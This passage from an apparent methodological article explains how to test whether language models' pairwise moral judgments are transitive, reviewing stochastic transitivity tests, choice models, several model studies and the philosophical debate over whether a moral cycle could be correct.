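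The fourth and fifth rows, which Wasson and colleagues use as examples, show that answers can pass either the weak test or the mixture test and fail the other. The fourth row passes the weak test because the ranking A, B, C fits at least half the answers on every pair. It fails the mixture test because a mixture would require the model to judge A worse than C every time. The fifth row fails the weak test because its majorities form a cycle, but it passes the mixture test because a mixture can produce a cycle that weak.

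The fourth row barely passes the weak test. Some definitions treat a probability of exactly 0.5 as a tie, and a tie between A and C breaks transitivity when A is worse than B and B is worse than C. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) uses a definition under which the row fails. Changing 0.5 to 0.51 gives an example that passes the weak test under either definition and still fails the mixture test.

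With up to five items, choice probabilities fit a mixture of rankings if they satisfy the triangle inequalities. With more items, they must also meet other conditions, so Wasson and colleagues listed all 5,040 rankings of their seven principles and used a linear program to look for weights that reproduced all 21 probabilities. Ten acts have 3.6 million rankings, so it is easier to start by checking the triangle inequality in each of the 120 triads. One violation rules out a mixture, but probabilities with no violations may still not fit one.

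These tests can identify the model described earlier that names the worse act 60% of the time, no matter how far apart the two acts are. Its answers pass the weak, strong and mixture tests but fail only the 90% test.

An indecisive model also passes the mixture test easily. Song and colleagues had 20 open-weight models choose between gambles, using 30 combinations of gamble set and question format. When they raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, the average number of combinations that passed the mixture test rose from 25.2 to 28.1. A higher temperature pushes every probability toward 50%, and 50% on every pair fits a mixture that draws all rankings equally often. The number that passed the weak test stayed about the same, because temperature doesn't change which answer is more likely.

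The appropriate test depends on what the model is for. In a companion paper, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), Regenwetter and colleagues recommend abandoning weak stochastic transitivity as a model of one person's preferences, because someone whose preferences vary but are always transitive can fail it. A mixture of rankings is a problem, however, when a model must apply one fixed protocol, because it would treat similar cases differently. Wasson and colleagues suggest the 90% test for that setting and the mixture test for systems meant to reflect several moral outlooks.

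### The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models

The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are stricter than any of these conditions because they predict the exact probability for every pair from one score per item. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between two items' scores, so the odds multiply along a ranking. If a language model judges A worse than B with odds of 9 to 1, and B worse than C with the same odds, Bradley–Terry predicts that it will judge A worse than C with odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of 98.8%. The Thurstone model uses the normal distribution instead, and predicts 99.5% for the same pair if every item's score varies by the same amount.

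The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models both give each item a fixed score and add random noise on each occasion. The noisy scores always put the items in some order, so the choices fit a ranking mixture. The item with the higher average score also wins more than half the time, so the choices pass the weak test. If a set of choice probabilities fails either test, neither model can describe it exactly.

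Either model can predict most choices even when the preferences contain cycles. For example, 30 acts could fall into ten groups of three, where the groups differ greatly in severity but the three acts within each group form a cycle. Of the 435 pairs, 405 join acts from different groups, and a fitted scale will predict all of those correctly. Its accuracy on pairs left out of the fitting will be at least 93%, even though every act belongs to a cycle. The fitted scores can't show these cycles, because scores always form a ranking. A tester should therefore report accuracy separately for pairs with similar scores.

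Chawla and colleagues tested the shared prediction of strong stochastic transitivity directly. They ordered the items by average win rate and, for every three items A, B and C in that order, measured how far P(AC) fell below the larger of P(AB) and P(BC), counting zero if it did not. They then compared the average shortfall with simulations in which the probability of winning depended only on the gap between two items' scores, without assuming any particular curve. The real shortfall was larger than the simulated ones in nearly all combinations of model and task. The difference remained significant when they analyzed each wording and option order separately.

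They conclude that no single ordering with independent noise of the same kind on every item can explain the choices. This does not rule out every ranking, because a model can violate strong stochastic transitivity and still follow one ranking on every pair, as the second adviser does.

The finding also doesn't rule out the Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which gives each item its own variance. Suppose A and B have average scores of 1 and 0 and a variance of 0.1 each, while C has an average of −0.5 and a variance of 4. The model will judge A worse than B 99% of the time, B worse than C 60% of the time, and A worse than C only 77% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, although all three items lie on one scale.

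### Deciding whether sampled answers pass

A tester can check the conditions directly with first-token probabilities, but sampled answers contain noise and also need a statistical test. The usual test assumes that weak stochastic transitivity holds and looks for significant evidence against it. Ordinary significance thresholds are wrong here because the condition has a sharp boundary at one half. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some students had intransitive preferences among gambles. Regenwetter and colleagues describe how two other researchers reanalyzed his data in 1985 with the correct distribution and found that only one of the violations was statistically significant.

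Failing to find a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity doesn't show that it holds, since a small study will rarely find one. Toyoda therefore reverses the test, assuming that transitivity fails and looking for strong evidence that it holds. For each triad, the test measures how far the observed rates are from the nearest set of probabilities that would break transitivity. The smallest of these distances must exceed 4.23 to conclude at the 5% level that transitivity holds, whatever the number of items.

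This standard is demanding for the study of ten acts with 100 answers per pair. By Toyoda's formula, each act must win at least 61 of 100 comparisons with every act two or more places below it in the ranking, though neighboring acts can be somewhat closer. If a study falls short, the tester can say that it found no significant cycle, but not that it showed the model is transitive.

Toyoda's test assumes that the answers are independent, so each question needs a new conversation. In the gamble study, when Song and colleagues showed 12 models their ten most recent choices before each question, the average number of combinations that passed the weak test fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30.

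### Seven moral principles and five models

The most thorough application of these tests to moral choices is the 2026 study by Wasson and colleagues. Its seven principles are authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. They come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the distinct concerns that people weigh in moral judgment. Each model answered 252 questions, which covered 21 pairs of principles in each of the six groups of vignettes, with each pair shown in both orders. Wasson and colleagues treated each group in each order as a separate choice set of 21 first-token probabilities, which gave 12 sets per model and 60 in all.

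| Model | Sets passing the weak test | Sets passing the 90% test | Sets passing the mixture test | Groups with the same result in both orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
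| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model on every measure except the mixture test, where DeepSeek matched it. DeepSeek passed the weak test nearly as often as GPT-5.2 but never passed the 90% test. Its answers usually fit one ranking, but it did not follow that ranking consistently on every pair.

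Most of the sets that failed the weak test came close to passing. The violations that Wasson and colleagues list add up to 39 circular triads among the 2,100 in the study, or 1.9%, compared with 25% for coin flips. Of the 24 failing sets, 15 contained only one circular triad, so reversing a single answer would have restored a ranking. The tests have no margin for near-ties, so a whole set fails if a model gives a probability of 0.499 where the ranking needs 0.5.

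Wasson and colleagues take the 13 passes on the mixture test as little evidence that models draw on several rankings. The failures also need caution, because a very decisive model can fail the test through small irregularities in its probabilities. At least three of the sets that failed it passed the 90% test, so the model followed one ranking at least nine times in ten on every pair. The second row of the earlier table shows how this can happen. A mixture that puts A above B 99% of the time and B above C 99% of the time must put A above C at least 98% of the time, so the 95% in that row is too low.

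Some researchers would attribute such irregularities to error. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts the mixture approach, in which a person samples from a mixture of preferences on each choice, with the approach Birnbaum and colleagues took in earlier experiments. They assumed that each participant has one fixed preference and makes errors, with a separate error rate for each pair. A fixed ranking with such errors can produce 99%, 99% and 95%, and it always passes the weak test if every error rate is below one half.

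### What changed when the order was reversed

Reversing the order changed the ranking or its violations in 26 of 30 cases, but the rankings that Wasson and colleagues list show that some of these changes were trivial and others drastic. In 14 cases, the answers fit a ranking in both orders. Nine of these came from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, and in those nine the two rankings differed on at most three of the 21 pairs. In two of the nine, both from GPT-5.2, the rankings were identical.

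The other five came from Llama, Gemini and Grok, and in these one ranking was nearly the reverse of the other. Swapping the two vignettes changed the winner in 17 to 20 of the 21 pairs of vignettes, which means the model chose the same position both times. These five pairs of rankings therefore mostly reflect position. A model that chooses by position can still produce a ranking if the pairs of vignettes follow the order of a list, which may have happened here. The five pairs of rankings account for ten of the 36 sets that passed the weak test.

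Two of the four cases that did not change are cycles. In the second group of vignettes, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each broke transitivity in both orders on the same three acts: a staff member interrupts a mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former US general says that he would never buy an American product. Position bias is unlikely to explain a cycle that appears in both orders and in two models, so these acts are good candidates for further testing.

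### How averaging can create a ranking

Wasson and colleagues then averaged the 12 probabilities that each model gave for each pair of principles and ran the tests again. Four of the five models now passed both the weak test and the mixture test, but none passed the 90% test. Gemini passed the mixture test even though it had failed it in all 12 separate sets. Those four models all ranked violations of physical care as the most serious and violations of loyalty as the least, as most people did in an earlier study of the same principles.

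GPT-5.2's pooled ranking is the same as the one it gave in both orders for the fourth group. The pooled rankings for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of their separate sets. Wasson and colleagues write that this was true of every model, but their own list shows the GPT-5.2 match.

Averaging sets of answers that pass the mixture test cannot produce a failure, because the set of possible mixtures is convex, meaning that the average of any two members is also a member. Suppose one set of answers follows one mixture of rankings and another set follows a different one. Averaging them gives the same probabilities as flipping a coin to decide which mixture to draw from, and the result is also a mixture of rankings. Averaging sets that fail, however, can produce a pass.

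In this invented example, two sets contain opposite cycles and their average has a ranking that appears in neither.

| Choice set | P(AB) | P(BC) | P(AC) | Majority pattern | Mixture test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Cycle | Fails |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.95 | Opposite cycle | Fails |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.525 | A, B, C | Passes |

The probabilities that pass the weak test do not form a convex set, so averaging two sets that each fit a ranking can also produce a cycle. Wasson and colleagues give an example with the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C. These are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in the other, and their averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle. Something similar happened to Llama 4. Its separate sets of answers had at most five circular triads each, but the pooled answers had 11, more than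 the 8.75 that coin flips would produce on average.

This complicates the advice to ask each pair in both orders and combine the answers, but the advice still holds. The order in which acts are listed has nothing to do with how wrong they are, so a tester has good reason to cancel its effect. In the earlier example of a model that strongly prefers the first option, showing each pair in only one order produced a cycle that fails both the weak and the mixture test. Averaging the two orders gives 55% for A over B, 55% for B over C and 61% for A over C. These figures pass both tests and correctly show the model's underlying ranking.

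Averaging over different vignettes is harder to justify. A model may reasonably judge a professor's unfair grade worse than graffiti on a courthouse, but a teenager's broken curfew worse than cheating at cards with strangers. Averaging the two gives a probability for "fairness against authority" that describes neither choice. Wasson and colleagues averaged over orders and vignettes together, so their result doesn't show how much of the apparent ranking came from each.

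Averaging over the two orders can also mislead if they disagree on most pairs. If the two rankings are mirror images, the averaged probability for each pair will tend to be close to 50%, and small leftover differences will decide the ranking. The gamble study by Song and colleagues points to the same problem. Models passed the 75% and 90% tests substantially more often before the two orders were averaged. Afterward, only two of the 20 models ever passed either test, because much of the models' apparent certainty had come from the position of the options.

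For each set of acts, a tester should therefore run the weak test on the answers from each order separately and on the combined answers, and report how many pairs kept the same winner when the order was swapped. A ranking from the combined answers is convincing only if most pairs kept the same winner. The tester should not average over different examples of a principle before testing, though if such an average fails the mixture test, at least one of the separate sets must fail it too.

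### Is 60% a high rate?

The 36 passes out of 60 on the weak test are far above chance, since a model that flipped a coin for every pair would pass only 0.24% of the time. Excluding the ten mirror-image sets still leaves 26 passes. The 13 passes on the mixture test are also far above chance, because random probabilities rarely fit a mixture. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) reports that with only five items, 12% of all possible sets of probabilities pass the weak test and 5% pass the mixture test. Both shares fall quickly as the number of items grows.

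However, beating chance is a low standard. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* criticizes studies that treat preferences as transitive unless intransitive patterns occur more often than expected by chance. With ten or more items, nearly all possible patterns are intransitive, so even a person who chose at random would count as transitive. The vignettes are also only loosely matched for severity, which makes a ranking easier to produce.

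The best model, GPT-5.2, produced the same ranking in both orders for only two of six groups. Of the 60 sets, 52 failed the 90% test. Sampling noise can't explain the failures, because Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities directly.

The results also come from five models that answered without reasoning and that newer models have replaced. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would add transitive structure. Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning made five of six models more consistent, but they tested outcomes with a known order, not conflicting moral principles. Testing a reasoning model on the same vignettes would take 12,600 complete replies, 50 for each of the 252 questions.

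## Explaining a cycle that survives the checks

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek share a cycle among the interrupted mayor, the insulted woman and the disloyal general, and position bias is an unlikely cause. If a cycle like this also survives rewording and many more answers, it needs another explanation. The model might draw on several rankings, use one scale with unusual noise, or weigh different considerations in different pairs. Some philosophers would add that the cycle could be correct.

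### Several rankings mixed together

The oldest explanation comes from voting. When the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each make up a third of the votes, or of a model's answers, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

The shares don't have to be equal, and the cycle remains as long as each ranking supplies less than half of the answers. If the model follows A, B, C more than half the time, it also chooses A over C more than half the time, which removes the cycle. For the same reason, a model that follows only two rankings without error never produces a cycle.

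The share of the mixture that these three rankings would have to make up is the sum of the rates for A over B, B over C, and C over A, minus 1. This is because each of the three rankings agrees with two of those choices, while each of the other three possible rankings agrees with only one. If every rate is 60%, the sum is 1.8, so 80% of the answers would have to follow the three rankings. A sum above 2 would require more than 100% of the answers, so no mixture of rankings could produce it.

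A mixture of rankings is easiest to picture in a reasoning model, which might base its reasoning mainly on physical harm in one reply and on disrespect in the next. The tester can sort the replies by the main consideration in their reasoning and check whether each group fits a ranking. The idea is less clear for a model that answers with a single digit, because it computes one probability for that digit and may never select a ranking first. In either case, if competing rankings caused the cycle, an instruction to judge only by physical harm should remove it.

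### What a mixture explains in the Moral Machine answers

Chawla and colleagues make the most detailed case for mixtures. Besides the 50 Moral Machine characters and 50 US cities, their seven models compared 50 jokes by how funny they are and 50 radioactive isotopes by half-life. Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models to the answers:

P(A over B) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θₖ(A) − θₖ(B)) ]

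In this formula, the language model follows ranking k with probability πₖ. It then flips a fair coin with probability αₖ, and otherwise chooses according to that ranking's scores, θₖ. The fit allowed up to five rankings.

The effective number of rankings, the exponential of the entropy of the weights, is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 5 if five rankings share it equally. The human answers to the same dilemmas split into three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, for an effective number of 2.6. The ranking with the most weight puts children and pregnant women above executives and criminals, and the second puts doctors and executives above children and pregnant women. Many people contributed these answers, so the 2.6 may reflect disagreement between people rather than changes of mind within one person.

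The table compares each model's effective number with how badly the model failed strong stochastic transitivity. The last column gives the average shortfall beyond what simulations of one noisy scale produced. Chawla and colleagues calculated this excess for each of eight combinations of wording and option order, and the table shows the median.

| Model | Effective number of rankings | Excess shortfall, in percentage points |
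| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 8.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 9.2 |

The excess was positive in all eight combinations for every model. But if mixtures were the main cause, models with more rankings should have a larger excess, and the table shows no such pattern. GPT-OSS has nearly four effective rankings and the smallest excess. Gemma 4 has only one, so its failures must have some other cause. DeepSeek has 4.9, close to the fit's limit of five, so it may have even more rankings, or the fit may be using five rankings to approximate a pattern that is not a mixture.

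The factual questions show that a mixture of rankings can also describe a mistake. For four of the seven models, fitting the answers about city populations took more than two effective rankings. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but in the mixture fitted to DeepSeek's answers it came third in two rankings, which together had 41% of the weight, and 41st in the ranking with the most weight. Moral cycles could arise in the same way if a model sometimes misreads one act, and they would then all pass through that act.

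Tests on hidden answers give better support for the mixture. Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted each model to the rest, and predicted the hidden answers. In most cases the mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry scale, with or without random coin flips. Its largest gains were on the Moral Machine and the half-lives, and it gained little or nothing on cities and jokes. Overfitting can't explain these gains, because the models weren't fitted to the hidden pairs.

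However, the comparison tested the mixture only against single-scale models. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of statistical methods, describes a Bradley–Terry model that places each item on a plane instead of a line. Such a model can represent cycles without a mixture. The mixture would have to predict better than models like this to show that the choices come from several rankings and not from several dimensions compared at once.

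Chawla and colleagues also don't report whether the choice rates satisfy the triangle inequality, which their mixture requires. Most choice sets in the study by Wasson and colleagues failed the mixture test.

### Can one noisy scale still explain the answers?

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single scale, however noisy, explains the inconsistencies. They assume that every noisy scale satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, but a Thurstone scale with unequal variances can violate it, as the earlier example with rates of 99%, 60% and 77% showed. An act with an ambiguous description could have an unusually large variance if the model treated it as serious in some replies and trivial in others.

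No Thurstone scale, even one with correlated noise, can explain a majority cycle that is too strong to be sampling error. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) discusses a broad family of models in which the choice probability depends on the gap between two scores divided by a distance between the items. The Thurstone formula belongs to this family, with √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) as the distance. All models in the family satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the smaller of those two rates. The earlier example satisfies this condition because 77% is above 60%, but a majority cycle always violates it.

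A single scale can produce a cycle if its noise is not bell-shaped. For example, suppose A, B and C are three-sided dice numbered 2, 4, 9 for A, 1, 6, 8 for B, and 3, 5, 7 for C. Each die averages 5, but A beats B in five of the nine possible outcomes, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) makes a similar point using dice with different averages and very different variances. These three dice can't tie, so each roll also ranks them, which makes this a mixture of rankings as well as a noisy scale. With three independent dice, the three win rates can't all exceed about 62%, so a stronger cycle needs another explanation.

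Two features of the experiment also weaken the case against a single scale. First, analyzing each option order separately doesn't remove position bias. Suppose a model judges A worse than B, and B worse than C, by 1 each in log-odds, and listing an option first adds 0.8 to its log-odds of being picked as worse. If C comes first in both of its pairs and A comes before B, the model picks A as worse than B 86% of the time, B as worse than C 55%, and A as worse than C 77%. This fails strong transitivity although the model has one scale. Second, although combining the two orders cancels this bias and the combined answers also failed in nearly all cases, those answers pooled four wordings. Averaging the two orders within each wording would be a better test.

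The labels may also have contributed. Chawla and colleagues describe drawing two random letters for each pair and keeping them for every question about that pair. A model that prefers some letters to others will then favor one item for a reason unrelated to the item. Letter preferences can't explain the gains in prediction, because a preference in one set of pairs doesn't help to predict a hidden pair with different letters. The gains are therefore better evidence against a simple Bradley–Terry scale than the failures of strong transitivity are, though a Thurstone scale with unequal noise might produce the same gains.

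A strong majority cycle would be more direct evidence. GPT-OSS's cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman is a candidate. But Chawla and colleagues picked it from 19,600 triads as an illustration, and chance alone can produce some cycles among that many.

### Switching between considerations

A model can also produce a cycle by using different considerations for different pairs. Suppose a judge thinks that an act is worse if it costs the victim more money. The judge ignores differences of $100 or less because estimates of losses are unreliable, and then calls the more deliberate act worse. Consider three acts:

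- A: a man spends a month planning a fraud that costs his neighbor $200.
- B: a man tells a lie on the spur of the moment that costs his neighbor $300.
- C: a man carelessly forgets to pass on a message, which costs his neighbor $400.

The losses in A and B differ by only $100, so the judge ignores the difference and calls A worse because it is more deliberate. It calls B worse than C for the same reason. But the two ignored differences add up to $200 between A and C, which is enough for the judge to call C worse than A.

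Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, called this rule a lexicographic semiorder and used it to produce cycles in some students' choices between gambles. His example is an employer who cares most about intelligence but treats applicants whose IQ scores are within three points as equally bright, and hires the more experienced one. The threshold alone makes ties intransitive but doesn't create cycles. Cycles arise when the second consideration breaks those ties. A forced choice encourages this because the model can't answer "equal".

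Switching can produce much stronger cycles than a mixture can. The judge in the example answers each question the same way every time, so the three rates add up to 3. The rule also predicts how the ranking will change when the tester changes the losses. If the losses are $200, $250 and $300, no difference exceeds $100, so deliberateness decides every pair and the ranking is A, B, C. If they are $200, $400 and $600, the loss decides every pair and the ranking is C, B, A. Competing rankings give no particular reason to expect a cycle to become one ranking when the losses are closer together and the reverse ranking when they are further apart.

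A judge can also switch gradually, by weighing every difference but giving large ones more than proportional weight. Suppose a $100 difference in loss counts for 1 and a $200 difference for 4, while one step in deliberateness counts for 1.5 and two steps for 3. The judge again calls A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. In *Violations of transitive preference* (2024), Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues compared this kind of weighing model with a threshold model on human gambling choices. The weighing model fitted significantly better for about a fifth of participants.

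A check that Birnbaum (2010) calls attribute integration can distinguish a threshold rule from gradual weighing. The tester starts with a pair in which the model judges A worse than B, then separately tries two changes to B, raising the loss and making the act slightly more deliberate. Each change is too small to reverse the judgment on its own. The tester then makes both changes together. If the judgment now reverses, the model is adding considerations up rather than applying a threshold rule. Birnbaum found that most people add considerations up and that very few show the cycles that one version of the threshold rule predicts.

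Chawla and colleagues mention comparison on several dimensions as a known source of cycles, but they test only mixtures. The cycle that GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek share would be a good place to look for switching, because one of its three acts is disrespectful, one is hurtful and one is disloyal. The tester could write milder and harsher versions of each act, as Ajayi and colleagues did for their outcomes, and see whether the cycle becomes a ranking at predictable points.

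### Could a moral cycle be correct?

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued that switching can be the right way to compare outcomes, rather than a shortcut that leads a judge into error, and that "better than" might therefore not be transitive.

Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, describes an example from Rachels. The first outcome is one year of excruciating agony. Each later outcome lasts twice as long as the one before it, with slightly less intense pain. The 26th and last is about 34 million years of mild pain, like the discomfort of a hangnail. To many people, each outcome seems better than the next, but the last seems better than the first.

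Rachels (1998) relies on the principle that pains of enormously different intensity differ in kind. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, gives a more general explanation. If each outcome had a fixed amount of goodness that depended only on its own features, "better than" would be transitive for the same reason that "is a higher number than" is. But he thinks the factors that matter may depend on which outcomes we compare. Multiplying intensity by duration seems right when we compare neighboring outcomes, but not when we compare the first with the last, because agony devastates part of a life and a hangnail hardly affects it.

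The pain example has the same structure as the three costly acts. One consideration decides the choice when the outcomes are close on the other, and the other decides it when they are far apart. The choice rates therefore can't show whether a model's switching is a mistake, because that depends on whether the reasons for switching are good.

Temkin used to conclude that "better than" is not transitive. He now argues only that transitivity conflicts with two other attractive claims: that a slightly milder pain is worse if it lasts much longer, and that no duration of a very mild pain is as bad as years of torture. He thinks rejecting any of the three has implausible consequences and does not say which one to reject.

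The philosopher John Broome thinks transitivity is part of the meaning of "better", so "better than" is transitive as a matter of logic, just as "taller than" is. Temkin replies that people can define the word that way, but that in another sense, A is better than B if there is most reason, all things considered, to rank A above B. Whether that relation is transitive depends on what the reasons are, not on a definition.

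**Are the intuitions reliable?** Broome also doubts judgments about very large numbers. No one can picture 34 million years of mild pain, so the feeling that it is better than a year of agony may be wrong. Total utilitarians accept that enough mild pain is worse than torture. Temkin estimates that over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked give the answers his argument relies on. But *Vaulting Intuition* (Voorhoeve 2013) cites a study of a related question, about helping different numbers of people, in which only a minority held the combination of views that leads to a cycle.

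According to *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve object that the general form of the argument is invalid because it may never reach the end of the series. If the steps can be arbitrarily small, the pain could keep getting milder without ever becoming mild, much as Zeno's runner never finishes the race. A series with a fixed number of steps, like the one with 26 outcomes, avoids this problem, but the argument then works only if people accept each particular step.

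Nebel adds pleasures to the example so that it starts with a bad outcome and ends with a good one. The first outcome is a year of agony with about 100 million years of mild pleasure, and the last is three years of ecstasy with about 34 million years of mild pain. Each step seems to make things worse, yet the last outcome seems better than the first.

Nebel then applies the principle that anything worse than something bad is bad. The first outcome is bad and the second is worse, so the second is bad too, and so on to the last, which seems good. This argument does not assume transitivity. Someone who accepts the cycle must either reject the principle or say that nothing is good or bad. Nebel tentatively suggests that the cycle rests on the same mistake as the argument that a billionaire isn't rich because one extra dollar never makes anyone rich.

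**Are the options the same in every comparison?** Voorhoeve considers a choice between saving one young person from death, saving 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, and saving several billion from a very slight one. Suppose we should choose the 10,000 over the one and the billions over the 10,000, but the one over the billions. On the view he describes, very slight harms count against considerable ones but become irrelevant when a life is at stake. Saving the billions while leaving someone to die is then a different option from saving them when no life is at stake. If the two are listed separately, the choices fit one ranking. Handfield's *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* also denies that cycles follow from an option's value depending on what it is compared with.

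Describing options in finer detail could remove any cycle, so the added detail has to be something that the moral view treats as a reason. The fact that a life is at stake qualifies, but the fact that an option came first does not. Temkin objects that finer descriptions make it harder to find the best option by comparing two at a time. Voorhoeve replies that transitivity matters mainly because it prevents situations in which every option is worse than some other one.

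If a model's cycle comes from a view like the one Voorhoeve describes, the model should choose the 10,000 when all three options are available, give the same reason for switching in new cases, and keep to that reason when the numbers and the order change. Anyone testing this should use new examples, since a model may have learned the published ones. The cycle among the interrupted mayor, the insulted woman and the disloyal general would be harder to defend in this way, because none of those acts involves a life or a very large number of people.

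### Which test separates which explanation

The sum of the three choice rates is a good first check because it requires no new questions. If it is clearly above 2, the tester can rule out mixtures and noisy scales. If it is lower, every explanation is still possible, and the tester has to change the acts or the question.

| Explanation | Expected choice rates | Expected result of a further test |
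| --- | --- | --- |
| One scale with bell-shaped noise | No majority cycle in the true rates. Strong transitivity can fail if some acts have more noise than others, but moderate transitivity holds. | The cycle disappears as the tester collects more answers. |
| One scale with independent noise of other shapes | A cycle is possible, but at least one of its rates is no higher than about 62%. | The cycle may disappear if the tester makes an ambiguous act clearer. |
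| Several rankings | The three rates add up to at most 2. | The cycle disappears when the question names one consideration to judge by. |
| Unreliable information about one act | The rates can look like those of a mixture. | Most cycles include that act, and they disappear when the tester supplies the missing fact. |
| Switching between considerations | All three rates can be close to 100%. | The cycle becomes one ranking when the acts are closer together and the reverse ranking when they are further apart. |
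| A justified cycle | The same as for switching. | The model gives the same reason for switching in new cases and makes a stable choice among all three options. Whether the reason is good is a question for moral argument. |

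## Comparing pairwise answers with full rankings and graded choices

A single ranked list cannot contain a cycle, so asking a model only for full rankings can hide one. The judge described earlier calls the $200 fraud worse than the $300 lie, the lie worse than the $400 lapse, and the lapse worse than the fraud. If asked for a list, the judge might write "fraud, lie, lapse", which does not show that it also calls the lapse worse than the fraud.

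The ranked list may still be the more considered answer. When the judge sees all three acts together, it can notice that two small differences in loss add up to a large one, and it can settle on one way of weighing them.

In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) wrote dilemmas with five steps of rising stakes and had models choose between two actions at each step. Models that saw all five steps at once were more consistent, but often applied one principle, such as strict utilitarianism, rigidly throughout. Models that saw each step alone favored care and were less coherent across steps. A model that ranks ten acts at once might likewise become consistent by ordering them all on a single consideration.

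Cycles can reappear when the tester requests many lists and adds them up. If a model draws on several rankings, as Chawla and colleagues propose, the totals can form a cycle like Condorcet's. The totals will always pass the mixture test because every list is a ranking, so a pass provides no information about the model.

### Measuring how well two formats agree

1. Collect the pairwise answers in both option orders.
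2. Ask the same question as a ranking task at least 20 times, in a new conversation each time, and shuffle the items every time. Count and discard lists that omit or repeat an item.
3. Compare each list with the order in which the model saw the items. Over many shuffles the correlation should average about zero. A clearly positive average means that the model is partly copying the order it saw.
4. For each pair, find the item that most lists put higher, and count the pairs where it differs from the majority pairwise answer.
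5. Convert the count d into Kendall's rank correlation, where n is the number of items:

τ = 1 − 2d / (n(n − 1)/2)

A τ of 1 means the two formats agree on every pair, 0 means they agree on half the pairs, and −1 means they disagree on all of them.

Suppose a model compares five acts: a nurse falsifies a patient's chart, a landlord keeps a deposit he owes, a student buys an essay, a man reads his sister's diary, and a driver parks in a space for disabled people. In pairwise questions, the model judges the nurse's act worse than each of the others and the driver's less wrong than each of the others, but its judgments of the remaining three form a cycle. When asked to rank all five from worst to least wrong, it usually answers chart, essay, deposit, diary, parking.

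| Pair | Worse act in the pairwise question | Worse act in the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deposit and essay | Deposit | Essay |
| Essay and diary | Essay | Essay |
| Diary and deposit | Diary | Deposit |
| The other seven pairs | Same in both formats | Same in both formats |

Two of the ten pairs differ, so τ is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. No list could score above 0.8, because every list contradicts at least one answer in the cycle.

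It is a mistake to turn the pairwise answers into a ranking before comparing them with the model's list, because three rankings fit these answers equally well, each contradicting one of them. Two of those rankings have a τ of 0.8 with the list, and the third has a τ of 0.4.

Five items are too few to give strong evidence that two rankings agree. Two random rankings of five items have a Kendall's tau of 0.6 or higher about 12% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time for ten items.

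A low τ between formats may come from inconsistency within either format rather than a difference between them. For example, when Wasson and colleagues swapped the option order, Grok's rankings of one group of vignettes before and after the swap had a τ of −0.71. Sparse data lowers agreement too. Pokharel and colleagues simulated comparisons among 30 items and built rankings from random fifths of the same set of answers. Those rankings agreed with each other at only about 0.55. The tester should therefore split each format's answers in half, calculate τ between the halves, and use those figures as the benchmark for agreement between formats.

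### Best–worst choice

Best–worst choice is a middle option between pairwise comparison and full ranking. The tester shows the model a small set of acts, usually four, and the model names the worst and the least wrong. With four acts, those two answers settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown.

Ten acts make 45 pairs, but 15 well-chosen sets of four are enough for each pair to appear in exactly two sets. The tester can then see whether the order of two acts changes with the acts around them. Cycles can occur across sets but not within one. The tester should shuffle the acts within each set and repeat the sets, as with full lists.

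Best–worst scaling does not always involve more than two options. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, used it to rank the moral principles behind four models' choices in 472 Chinese scenarios. Each scenario had only two options, so choosing one as best made the other worst, and the data were ordinary pairwise comparisons.

### What studies have found

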